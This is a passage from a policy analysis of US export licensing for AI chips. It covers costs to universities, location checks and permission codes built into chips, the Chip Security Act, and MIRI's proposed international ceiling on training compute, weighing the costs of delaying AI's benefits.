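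In mid-2022 CSET surveyed AI researchers at American institutions and received 410 complete responses, two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, *Resource Democratization*, 2024). Ninety per cent of respondents rated talent or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had abandoned projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of compute.

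Compute still mattered to the researchers surveyed, 76% of whom had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little of it. Academics were more likely than people in industry to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

The survey is out of date in one respect because it predates ChatGPT. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough, and that group has probably grown since. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the contact list responded. Only 17 respondents worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, so the results provide almost no evidence about start-ups. American institutions don't need an export licence to buy chips at home, so licensing can't have directly caused their shortages.

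*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions around the world in April 2024 about the hardware they could use. Most were doctoral students who heard about the survey from colleagues or online. They typically had one to eight chips for days at a time, or sometimes weeks. Only 10% could use H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting chips from a cloud company. Some complained of waiting two or three days for chips, and longer before conference deadlines. Jobs could not run across several servers on 41% of their institutions' clusters.

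A researcher in Oman came closest to complaining about licensing, saying that chips were hard to find in the Middle East. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Oman among the countries that have needed licences since 2023. But Oman's applications had a presumption of approval, so chips may have been scarce because few sellers bothered with a small market. A professor at an American liberal arts college, where no licence was needed, had four RTX 3090 gaming chips in a desktop computer.

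Many of the chips academics use fall outside the licence rules. The RTX 3090, which cost $1,300 at the time, and the A6000 workstation chip, at $4,800, are both well below the total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 at which the rules for data-centre chips begin. The A100 is just above that threshold.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated training times from short test runs, which roughly indicate what a researcher loses by having to use chips exempt from licensing. Pythia-1B, a small language model, would take 4 days to train on eight H100s and 22 days on eight A6000s. An H100 cost about six times as much as an A6000, so the researcher gets similar value for money and mainly loses time. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 32 days on the H100s and 264 days on the A6000s, a delay that could easily rule out the project. Workstation chips will also become a less reliable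 way to avoid licensing, because newer ones are faster and the limit is fixed.

### What scientific models need

Some of the best-known scientific models took very little compute to train. DeepMind trained its protein model AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about 11 days. Each core can do at most about 61.5 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so the total was no more than 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepMind trained GraphCast, its weather-forecasting model, on 32 newer Google chips for about four weeks.

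The table shows how long such models would take to train on 64 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, which is fairly typical. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 come from Epoch AI. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and its successors may well have used more compute.

| Model | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein structure | at most 7.5 × 10^21 | 3 days |
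| GraphCast (2023) | Weather forecasting | at most 2.1 × 10^22 | 10 days |
| ESM3 (2024) | Protein design | 1.1 × 10^24 | 16 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | General language | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 years |
| GPT-5 (2025) | General language | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | about 80 years |

These are final training runs, and a team also needs compute for experiments that fail. Even if the experiments took ten times as much compute as the final run, a university with 64 H100s could develop a model like GraphCast in about four months.

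Some scientific models need a lot of compute. The start-up EvolutionaryScale used at least fifty times as much for ESM3 as DeepMind did for GraphCast, and a company attempting a model like ESM3 needs hundreds of chips or more. Researchers who study large language models also need enough memory to run them, even if they never train one. Still, most academics do smaller-scale work. Between 70% and 80% of respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used their chips for tasks such as adapting existing models, running them and training small ones.

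### Sixty-four chips in three cities

Suppose universities in São Paulo, Kuala Lumpur and Zurich each order a cluster of 64 H100s. Each cluster has about 1 million TPP and costs $1.9 million at $30,000 a chip.

The 2025 Diffusion Rule let companies and universities in partner countries buy freely, but none of the three countries is on the list of partners in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). All three universities could still have used the exemption for small orders, which had a yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP, enough for 26 of these clusters. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported an official as saying that low-volume orders like those from universities would not need a licence.

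The exemption required little paperwork. The recipient had to sign a certification, and the exporter had to notify BIS beforehand only if a single shipment reached 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

The November 2026 rule abolished that exemption. For all but the five newly listed countries, it restored the older list of countries that need a licence, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Switzerland is not on that list, so the Zurich university can buy its cluster without a licence. The universities in São Paulo and Kuala Lumpur now need one even for a single H100. Chips already on their way when the rule came out had 30 days to arrive without a licence.

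No exemption for small orders replaced the old one. The National Law Review notes that most other licence exceptions are unavailable for the five countries. One remaining exception covers companies that develop, make or store the chips, so it does not help a university that wants to run them.

The rule's limit of 12 million TPP doesn't help either, because it applies only to renting computing power to Chinese and other restricted customers. Oddly, an American-owned data centre in Kuala Lumpur could rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, provided they used less than half of its computing power, while a university in the same city needs a licence for 64 chips of its own. BIS can at least hold the American owner responsible if the chips disappear.

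BIS will probably approve most university orders, since the buyers are easy to identify and the quantities are small. But it will judge each application case by case, based partly on how good the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS, and a university can't do much about either. Oman is in a group that still has a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman, so a university there may now find it easier to get a license than one in Malaysia.

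One reasonable objection to the old exemption is that it applied to each recipient separately, so a smuggler with ten front companies could have bought about 17,000 H100s a year. A smaller exemption for accredited universities would be much harder to abuse, because setting up a convincing fake university takes far more work than registering a company. If a hundred universities in the five countries each bought 64 chips this way, the total would be 6,400, less than 1% of the number BIS approved for Chinese buyers in six months.

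### What the licence adds to each chip

The supplier normally applies for the licence, but the university has to provide much of the information. BIS estimated in 2025 that each form takes at most an hour and a half. At $100 an hour, that costs at most $150, or a little over $2 for each of the 64 chips.

This figure covers filling in the form but not most of the work behind it. Under the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also required a firm purchase order with each application, though the order could be conditional on approval. A public university usually has to invite bids before it can sign such an order. If BIS requires the same now, the wait for a licence will begin only after the university has chosen a supplier.

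The satellite surveys give a more realistic range, though for a different industry. Large contractors spent 1.1% of their foreign sales on compliance, and small component suppliers spent 7.7%. At those rates, compliance on a $1.9 million order would cost $21,000 or $148,000, which is about $330 or $2,300 a chip. The higher figure is probably too high for AI chips, because satellite companies had to follow rules written for weapons.

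If the $21,000 is a fixed cost, it comes to about $2,600 a chip on an order of eight. Suppose a local reseller earns 5% on that $240,000 order. Its $12,000 margin wouldn't cover the compliance work, so unless the university pays more, the reseller is better off turning the order down. Licensing statistics don't include sales lost this way, because nobody applied for a license.

Waiting will usually cost more than the paperwork. Under the earlier assumptions about delayed orders, a 62-day wait costs the university about $145,000 and a 180-day wait about $420,000. These losses are proportional to the size of the order, so a small buyer loses no more per chip than a large one. But a doctoral student with a year of funding left could lose the whole project to the delay.

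### Renting from an American cloud

The universities in São Paulo and Kuala Lumpur can avoid the licence by renting from an exempt American cloud company, which spreads the small cost of monthly reports over thousands of chips. But renting for years costs more than buying. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. At the lower price of $2 an hour for each H100, a university that kept 64 chips busy 80% of the time would pay about $4.5 million in rent over five years. Buying and powering the chips would cost about $2.2 million.

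The owner also has to pay for staff and repairs, and some cloud providers give academics a discount, so the real difference is smaller than $2.3 million, but it is probably still several times the cost of getting a licence. A university that can afford its own cluster and will use it heavily is therefore usually better off applying and waiting. On the same assumptions, renting is cheaper if the chips would be busy less than about 37% of the time, so it suits a group that needs a lot of compute for only a few months.

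Start-ups are more likely to rent chips, because they can't tie up so much money in hardware. If they use an American cloud, the new licence requirement hardly affects them. If they use a Malaysian GPU-cloud operator, their bill would rise by less than 1% in the earlier example, where customers bore 9% of a cost equal to 8% of the chips' price. It would hurt them more if the operator closed and left them with fewer places to rent.

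Some small companies may also have trouble proving that they aren't Chinese. Holland & Knight think the new customer checks may have to cover control as well as formal ownership. A Singapore start-up with a large Chinese investor might have to explain its shareholders to a cloud company before it can rent more than a few hundred chips.

### Money, electricity and public computers

For most researchers, the $1.9 million price of the cluster is a much bigger obstacle than the licence. A university that can't find the money or the power for a cluster never gets as far as applying. A 10% rise in chip prices would add about $190,000, more than a two-month wait would cost. The 64 chips and their cooling would use about 730,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so paying an extra 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for five years would cost as much as the two-month wait.

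Governments can help more by paying for shared computers. In the United States, a proposed National AI Research Resource would have cost $2.25 billion, according to Gelles and colleagues, and the National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot in January 2024. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the EU's public AI centres give some start-ups free computing time. By late 2025 India's government had arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised average price of roughly 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour, well under half the $2 rental price used above.

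CSET warns that giving researchers more compute could widen the gap between them, because the people who want it most are often heavy users already. More of its 2022 survey respondents wanted grants than government computing time, presumably because a grant can also pay for staff. Fewer academics were working with very large models then, so these preferences may have changed.

A shared computer also makes the fixed cost of a licence trivial per user, because one application covers thousands of people, but a delay to that application can hold them all up. In 2024 Brazil's government announced plans for one of the five most powerful supercomputers in the world. If it uses American AI chips, it will now need a licence from BIS, and Brazilian researchers who would never have bought a chip themselves will have to wait for the decision.

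## Licences enforced by the chip itself

BIS makes a university in Kuala Lumpur apply for a licence to buy 64 chips largely because it can't easily check where they go after delivery. Researchers have proposed having the chips themselves enforce part of the licence. A chip could prove roughly where it is, stop when its permission runs out, or work at full speed with only a limited number of other chips. If officials trusted these controls, they might approve more sales, and faster. Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on exported AI chips, though only the location check appears to have run on AI chips so far.

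### Locating a chip by timing a signal

GPS is little help in locating chips inside a data centre, because its signals are too weak to reach them. In the leading alternative, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message over a network and times the answer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that advanced AI chips already contain a unique cryptographic key, so a chip can prove its identity when it replies.

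Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. A quick answer to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur could therefore rule out Guangzhou, about 2,500 km away. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several landmarks together give a better estimate of a chip's position.

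Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of chip-enforced licensing on H100s. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software to help customers monitor their chips. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, customers install the software themselves, and it reports the chips' health, workload and location but cannot switch them off.

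Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips by the end of November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software is therefore in use outside the laboratory, although BIS approved almost nine times as many chips for Chinese buyers alone in six months. How well it would detect smuggling is unknown. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

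### Permission codes and limited clusters

A permission code would let officials stop a chip, whereas a location check only gives them information. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version of an idea from Aarne, Fist, Withers and other researchers. A regulator would issue each chip a code in the form of a small, digitally signed file that allows a set amount of use. The chip would count down as it worked and halt at zero until its owner supplied a new file.

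The example in Petrie's report allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's operations. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a chip would use them up in just under a week. Software could request and install most of the codes automatically, and an owner could store several in advance. The regulator could also make each code last longer, which would reduce the work for everyone, but chips would then take longer to halt in an emergency.

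Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, using only firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. He pointed out that Nvidia had added a harder kind of restriction to some of its chips in 2021 to limit their use for mining cryptocurrency. But his proposal was only a design, and he did not have access to the chips' internal details. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is less optimistic. It judges that the H100's firmware protections are probably not secure enough and that new chips could be necessary. Petrie expected a hardware version to take two to four years.

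Limits on linking chips would target the largest training runs more directly. Each chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others. If each group held 256 chips, the university's 64 chips would work normally, but a laboratory could not efficiently combine tens of thousands of chips. BIS has asked the public to suggest similar limits.

Limiting how many chips can be grouped together is also the least developed of the three ideas. The nearest precedent is the H800, which had slower links between chips but no limit on how many a customer could connect. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. Under a group limit, an owner might be unable to replace a broken chip with one from another group, and a company with a lawful need for a bigger cluster would have to buy new hardware or ask for an exception.

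### Whether buyers would wait less

The cost argument for these controls is that officials refuse or delay many harmless sales because they can't rule out the harmful ones. Petrie suggested that chipmakers might accept permission codes if they could then sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Three companies that develop the tracking technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a letter that reliable location checks would speed up approvals and increase sales, and acknowledged that they would benefit. This account comes from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarised an NBC report.

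If BIS accepted a location check instead of a licence, the university could save far more than the check would cost. A 62-day wait for a licence costs the university about $145,000, or roughly $2,300 a chip. The highest published estimate for a network of landmarks is $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 a chip if a million exported chips share it. If BIS required both a licence and a location check, the check would only add to the cost.

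A location check could replace a licence only where the main worry is that someone will move the chips. That worry is the stated reason for the November 2026 licence requirement in Malaysia and its four neighbours on the list, so small local buyers are the best candidates. The check does nothing about renting, because it gives the same result for a chip in Johor whether the user is a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese AI laboratory. It also would not settle what the US government wants to sell to China, and that open question seems to be holding up many of the applications at BIS.

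Permission codes could in principle allow more sales, since a regulator that can disable a chip after it is sold has less reason to block the sale. But the buyers who would gain most are the ones the US government trusts least, and they have the most reason to fear that it would disable their chips.

### Building it and running it

Most of the cost estimates for timed signals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose researchers want stronger enforcement. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same research, put the firmware alone at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the landmark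 cost to 100 to 500 new servers at $25,000 a year each. The H100 demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers, so a real network might need fewer new machines.

The disagreement over cost hardly matters for Nvidia. Even $1.25 billion a year, a hundred times the highest estimate, would be less than 0.5% of its profits at the latest quarterly rate. A small chip designer that exported 5,000 chips a year and had to run its own landmarks for $2.5 million would spend $500 a chip, so a shared network would help it a great deal.

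Failures would cost much more under permission codes than under location checks, because a chip stops when its code doesn't arrive but keeps working while somebody investigates a failed location check. At $2 an hour per chip, a day's stoppage of 100,000 chips wastes $4.8 million of computing, and a halt in a few chips can interrupt a training run that uses thousands. Renewals would also have to continue during government shutdowns. If officials had been approving codes by hand during the 43-day shutdown in 2025, and owners had stored only a week's supply, 100,000 chips would have lost more than $170 million of computing time.

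The effect on privacy depends on what the system collects besides location. The timing of a reply gives a rough location and exposes none of the customer's data. Fleet Intelligence also records how hard the chips are working and how much power they draw, which a cloud company might not want its supplier to know. Location data would be useful to some customers because it could help show that a cloud company is processing data where the law requires, as Reuel and colleagues observe.

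Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares such mechanisms to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages and that almost nobody adopted. The comparison fits permission codes better than timed signals, because timed signals don't give anyone access to data or control of the chip. Still, any new firmware can contain mistakes, and few organisations have run these checks at scale.

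### China's complaint about the H20

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

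Nvidia denied it, and a few days later published a statement against building such features into any chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit and owners could not control. Fleet Intelligence is compatible with that position because customers install it and it cannot disable anything, but Nvidia had also been slow to support location checks that need no off-switch.

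The summons is weak evidence that tracking drives customers away, because Beijing already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and later held back H200s that Washington had approved. But the summons shows that an American bill can give another government grounds for distrust even before it passes. Buyers outside China have had few good alternatives to Nvidia, so their reluctance may not show up in sales for years.

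Their concern has some basis. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports location checks, plans to propose a law next year requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A firmware update could add Petrie's design to chips that customers already own. Even if today's software has no off-switch, as promised, whether it stays that way depends partly on what Congress does later.

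A $30,000 chip that loses its value evenly over five years is worth $15,000 on average. If its buyer sees a 1% chance each year that Washington will permanently disable it, the expected loss is $150 a year, or $750 in all. That is twelve times the cost per chip of the landmark network in the earlier example. The 1% is invented, but the calculation suggests that buyers' distrust could easily cost more than the engineering. An ordinary export licence creates a milder fear, because withholding one stops new deliveries but leaves the old chips running.

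### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster was among the sponsors of the House version. The bill originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. Industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a study of whether they were feasible.

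The bill became more flexible as it advanced. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In the June text published by the House Rules Committee, timed signals are only one way to comply. A company could also use regular inspections or inventories, or signed statements from an American company that keeps secure control of its chips. The department could accept other methods, and could set stricter requirements for some regions or companies than others.

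The text says it does not direct the department to require either an off-switch or a location check that needs physical changes to a chip. It applies to data-centre chips abroad and exempts those in the United States. If a check fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, companies could have to tell BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

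If the president signs the June version in December 2026, the latest dates would be as follows.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on methods and their costs | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | September 2027 |
| Final rules and first checks on exported chips | December 2027 |
| First review of stronger methods | December 2028 |
| Any requirement to use those stronger methods | about December 2030 |

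Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these deadlines are far too long for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, and that inspections should be random. IAPS estimates that timed signals would take about six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years, but for the stricter demands of an agreement between countries. The objection that new chip designs take two or three years is now much weaker, because the June text doesn't require new hardware.

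The industry's claim that tracking may be impossible has also weakened. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. On November 30, though, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the Fleet Intelligence software, which suggests that it thinks the software works.

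By early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package, with few changes. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for decades.

The bill could eventually make licensing easier for some buyers. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would recommend whether to allow chips with security mechanisms into more countries. But BIS wouldn't have to act on the recommendation or process applications faster, so buyers would get the checks by a fixed date with no guarantee of looser rules.

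### Who would pay for the checks

Chipmakers would pay for the firmware and probably the landmarks, but data-centre operators would do much of the continuing work. They would install the software, keep records and explain any failed checks. Inspections take more staff time, and CSET concluded in September that timed signals were the cheapest of the bill's main options, according to Infobae. But the signals don't suit data centres that stay offline for security, so those would still need inspections.

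American cloud companies would again find it easier to comply than local ones. A hyperscaler could satisfy the bill with periodic statements about its own chips. A Malaysian GPU-cloud operator could do so only if the department judged it reliable, and otherwise would probably need inspections or timed signals. Nvidia's new requirement already applies to specialist AI clouds outside the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, operators in the region must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips.

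Those operators can't easily refuse, and they can't easily raise their prices because they have American competitors nearby. The bill would let the Commerce Department waive its requirements only if the department found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they went against American national security interests, and that its existing export-control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. A burden on a foreign operator would therefore probably count towards a waiver only if it sent enough customers to a non-American supplier.

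## Proposed ceilings on AI training and the cost of delayed benefits

Export controls slow AI in some countries and leave others free to develop it as fast as they can. Some researchers want to slow it everywhere, because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people would escape human control and cause human extinction. For them, the purpose of a licence is to slow the most advanced AI. This also slows useful work, so people get some benefits later and others never.

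### MIRI's draft agreement

One of the strictest proposals came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has warned for many years about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to stop anyone building it. The treaty would limit the size of training runs. The United States and China would lead it, and it could last for decades.

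| Size of training run (FLOP) | Rule | Models of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed | AlphaFold 2 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | GraphCast |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | ESM3, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 |

A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are open-weight, so nobody could stop people from using them, but governments could stop large modifications.

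In the middle band, a developer would have to submit its code, give officials supervised access to all its training data and use only approved techniques. On-site inspectors from the US and China would both have to approve the run in writing. A university with 64 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in two to five days, depending on how efficiently it used them. If the inspectors took as long as BIS's average of 62 days, approval would take far longer than the training run.

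The treaty would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Five GB300s would exceed the limit on computing capacity. Every such cluster would have to be in a monitored site within 120 days. A large data centre could stay where it is, under private ownership, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move its chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The draft relies on inspectors because controls built into chips are not yet secure enough.

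Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so training a banned model on an unregistered cluster of that size would be impractical.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered computers, and better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. A central technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision.

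### The useful work that could continue

Most people who use AI today would notice little at first, because companies could keep running their existing models. Researchers could also adapt these models. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens, perhaps in a language it handles badly, takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP and would need no approval.

Running the largest open models privately would become harder. Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, more than the 1,280 that 16 H100s have. A hospital that wanted to run K3 on its own chips, so that patient records never left its control, would have to keep those chips at a monitored site.

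The draft encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, but the training limits still apply to that research. A successor to the protein-design model ESM3 would probably need an exemption. The technical body could grant exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars or other work it considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto them.

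Scher and colleagues hope the research limits will do negligible damage outside AI. The ban on better AI chips makes that doubtful, since scientists use the same chips for physics simulations. The computing power a dollar buys for AI training has grown by about 30% a year, according to figures cited in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). If that growth would otherwise have continued, a ten-year freeze would leave researchers with about one-fourteenth of the computing power they could have bought for the same money. Weather forecasters and drug designers would bear that loss along with the laboratories the treaty is meant to stop, and exempting a particular training run would not reverse it.

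### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a much milder request, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter and would go somewhat further, reads it as preparation for later coordination (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

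The letter sets no ceiling on training and restricts no research, so it immediately costs little more than developing the tools. Any delay to useful AI would come later, if governments used the tools. The signatories present the option to "buy time" as a way to realise AI's potential (quoted in Reece, 2026). MIRI's ceiling, by contrast, is below the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. The letter and MIRI's proposal could still be parts of one plan, since Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

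Some company leaders have also talked about slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios describes an industry in which competition keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone. A company that does so loses customers to its rivals and does little to reduce the danger, so it could lose less under a binding limit on everyone than through voluntary restraint.

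In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, and to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. Nobody can estimate the cost of such a framework without knowing what pace the laboratories would agree on.

### How much compute algorithmic research needs

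A ceiling on compute might also slow AI by depriving researchers of the chips they need to find better methods. To test this, Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, listed 36 improved methods that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, and recorded the capacity of the researchers' hardware where he could.

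The advances include the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, which took just 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop. Nine of the 36 advances took a negligible amount of compute. Many of those nine are ways to do the same calculation faster, so their inventors did not need to train a whole model to show they worked, though some needed hundreds of chips for a short test.

Barnett then asked how many of these advances researchers could have made under a cap. The table shows his results for the two strictest caps, and the results of applying MIRI's thresholds to his list. Hardware figures exist for only 23 of the advances.

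| Cap | Advances that fit under it |
|---|---|
| Total compute used to train GPT-2 (2019) | about half |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 |
| Hardware equal to 8 H100s | about half |
| Hardware equal to 16 H100s | 15 of 23 |

Barnett concludes that only very tight restrictions would dramatically slow this kind of progress. The table may overstate what a cap would prevent, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner, and because MIRI's limits apply to single training runs while Barnett's totals cover whole projects.

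Other gaps in the data, by contrast, could make research look less dependent on compute than it is. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and proving that a method works in a very large model can take much more compute than inventing it. The list also excludes the private methods of companies like OpenAI. The compute used for a typical advance is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, the median advance that needs a significant amount of compute will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and caps at that level could begin to slow research.

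For now, the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft would itself spare nearly all research on methods. If that research continued, the ceiling alone would not hold AI back for long. The compute needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the ceiling could match GPT-5, which took roughly 66 times as much compute, after about four years. A mild cap does little harm because it restrains little, and MIRI's draft avoids this weakness only by also banning much of the research. Researchers would therefore lose more to the research ban than to the ceiling.

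Barnett also infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow rivals' progress on algorithms. That inference seems too confident, because few of the papers tested their methods at full scale, where Chinese laboratories' shortage of chips is most severe.

### Training size as a measure of danger

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor guide to a model's risk, and that the relationship between the two keeps changing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, outscored GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute. A developer can also improve a small model by training it on a stronger model's answers, or by letting it work longer on each question. Scher and colleagues concede that this last method could weaken their plan.

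They reply that they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can, however, calculate the size of a training run in advance, and an inspector can check it. The technical body could also lower the threshold as training methods improve, and the research ban is meant to slow that improvement. The ban has a serious drawback, because it makes compute a better measure of danger by stopping much of the science that improves those methods.

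Even if training methods stopped changing, two models of the same size could be very different. A ceiling treats a protein model and a general-purpose agent alike. Exemptions could correct this, but only if officials judged in advance what each model would be able to do. Some of those judgments would be hard, because a system for designing proteins isn't obviously harmless either.

The harm from a poor measure depends on what happens to developers who cross the threshold. Under the American reporting rule of 2023, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have had to file some paperwork, whereas a ban would prevent the model from being built. A crude threshold is therefore better suited to deciding which training runs need closer review. MIRI's middle band works this way, though the review is itself demanding.

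### Putting a price on delay

A simple calculation shows what supporters and critics of a ceiling need to disagree about. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of the AI that a ceiling delays, and *T* the length of the delay in years. Let *p* be the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of a catastrophe, and *V* the value that the catastrophe would destroy. Delay is worthwhile if

*pV* > *BT*

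If the delayed AI would be worth $1 trillion a year, roughly 1% of world output, a ten-year delay costs $10 trillion. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and each life is valued at $1 million, *V* is $8,000 trillion. The delay is then worth its cost if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 10 / 8,000, or 0.125 percentage points.

The benefits could be much larger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might help cure. If it could prevent half of those deaths, *B* would be about $31 trillion a year, still valuing each life at $1 million. The next table changes the assumptions of the first example.

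| Assumptions | Reduction in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First example | 0.125 |
| Delay lasts one year | 0.0125 |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 3.9 |
| Catastrophe kills 1% of people | 12.5 |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths, and the catastrophe kills 1% of people | Over 100, so delay never pays |
| Future generations make *V* 100 times larger | 0.00125 |

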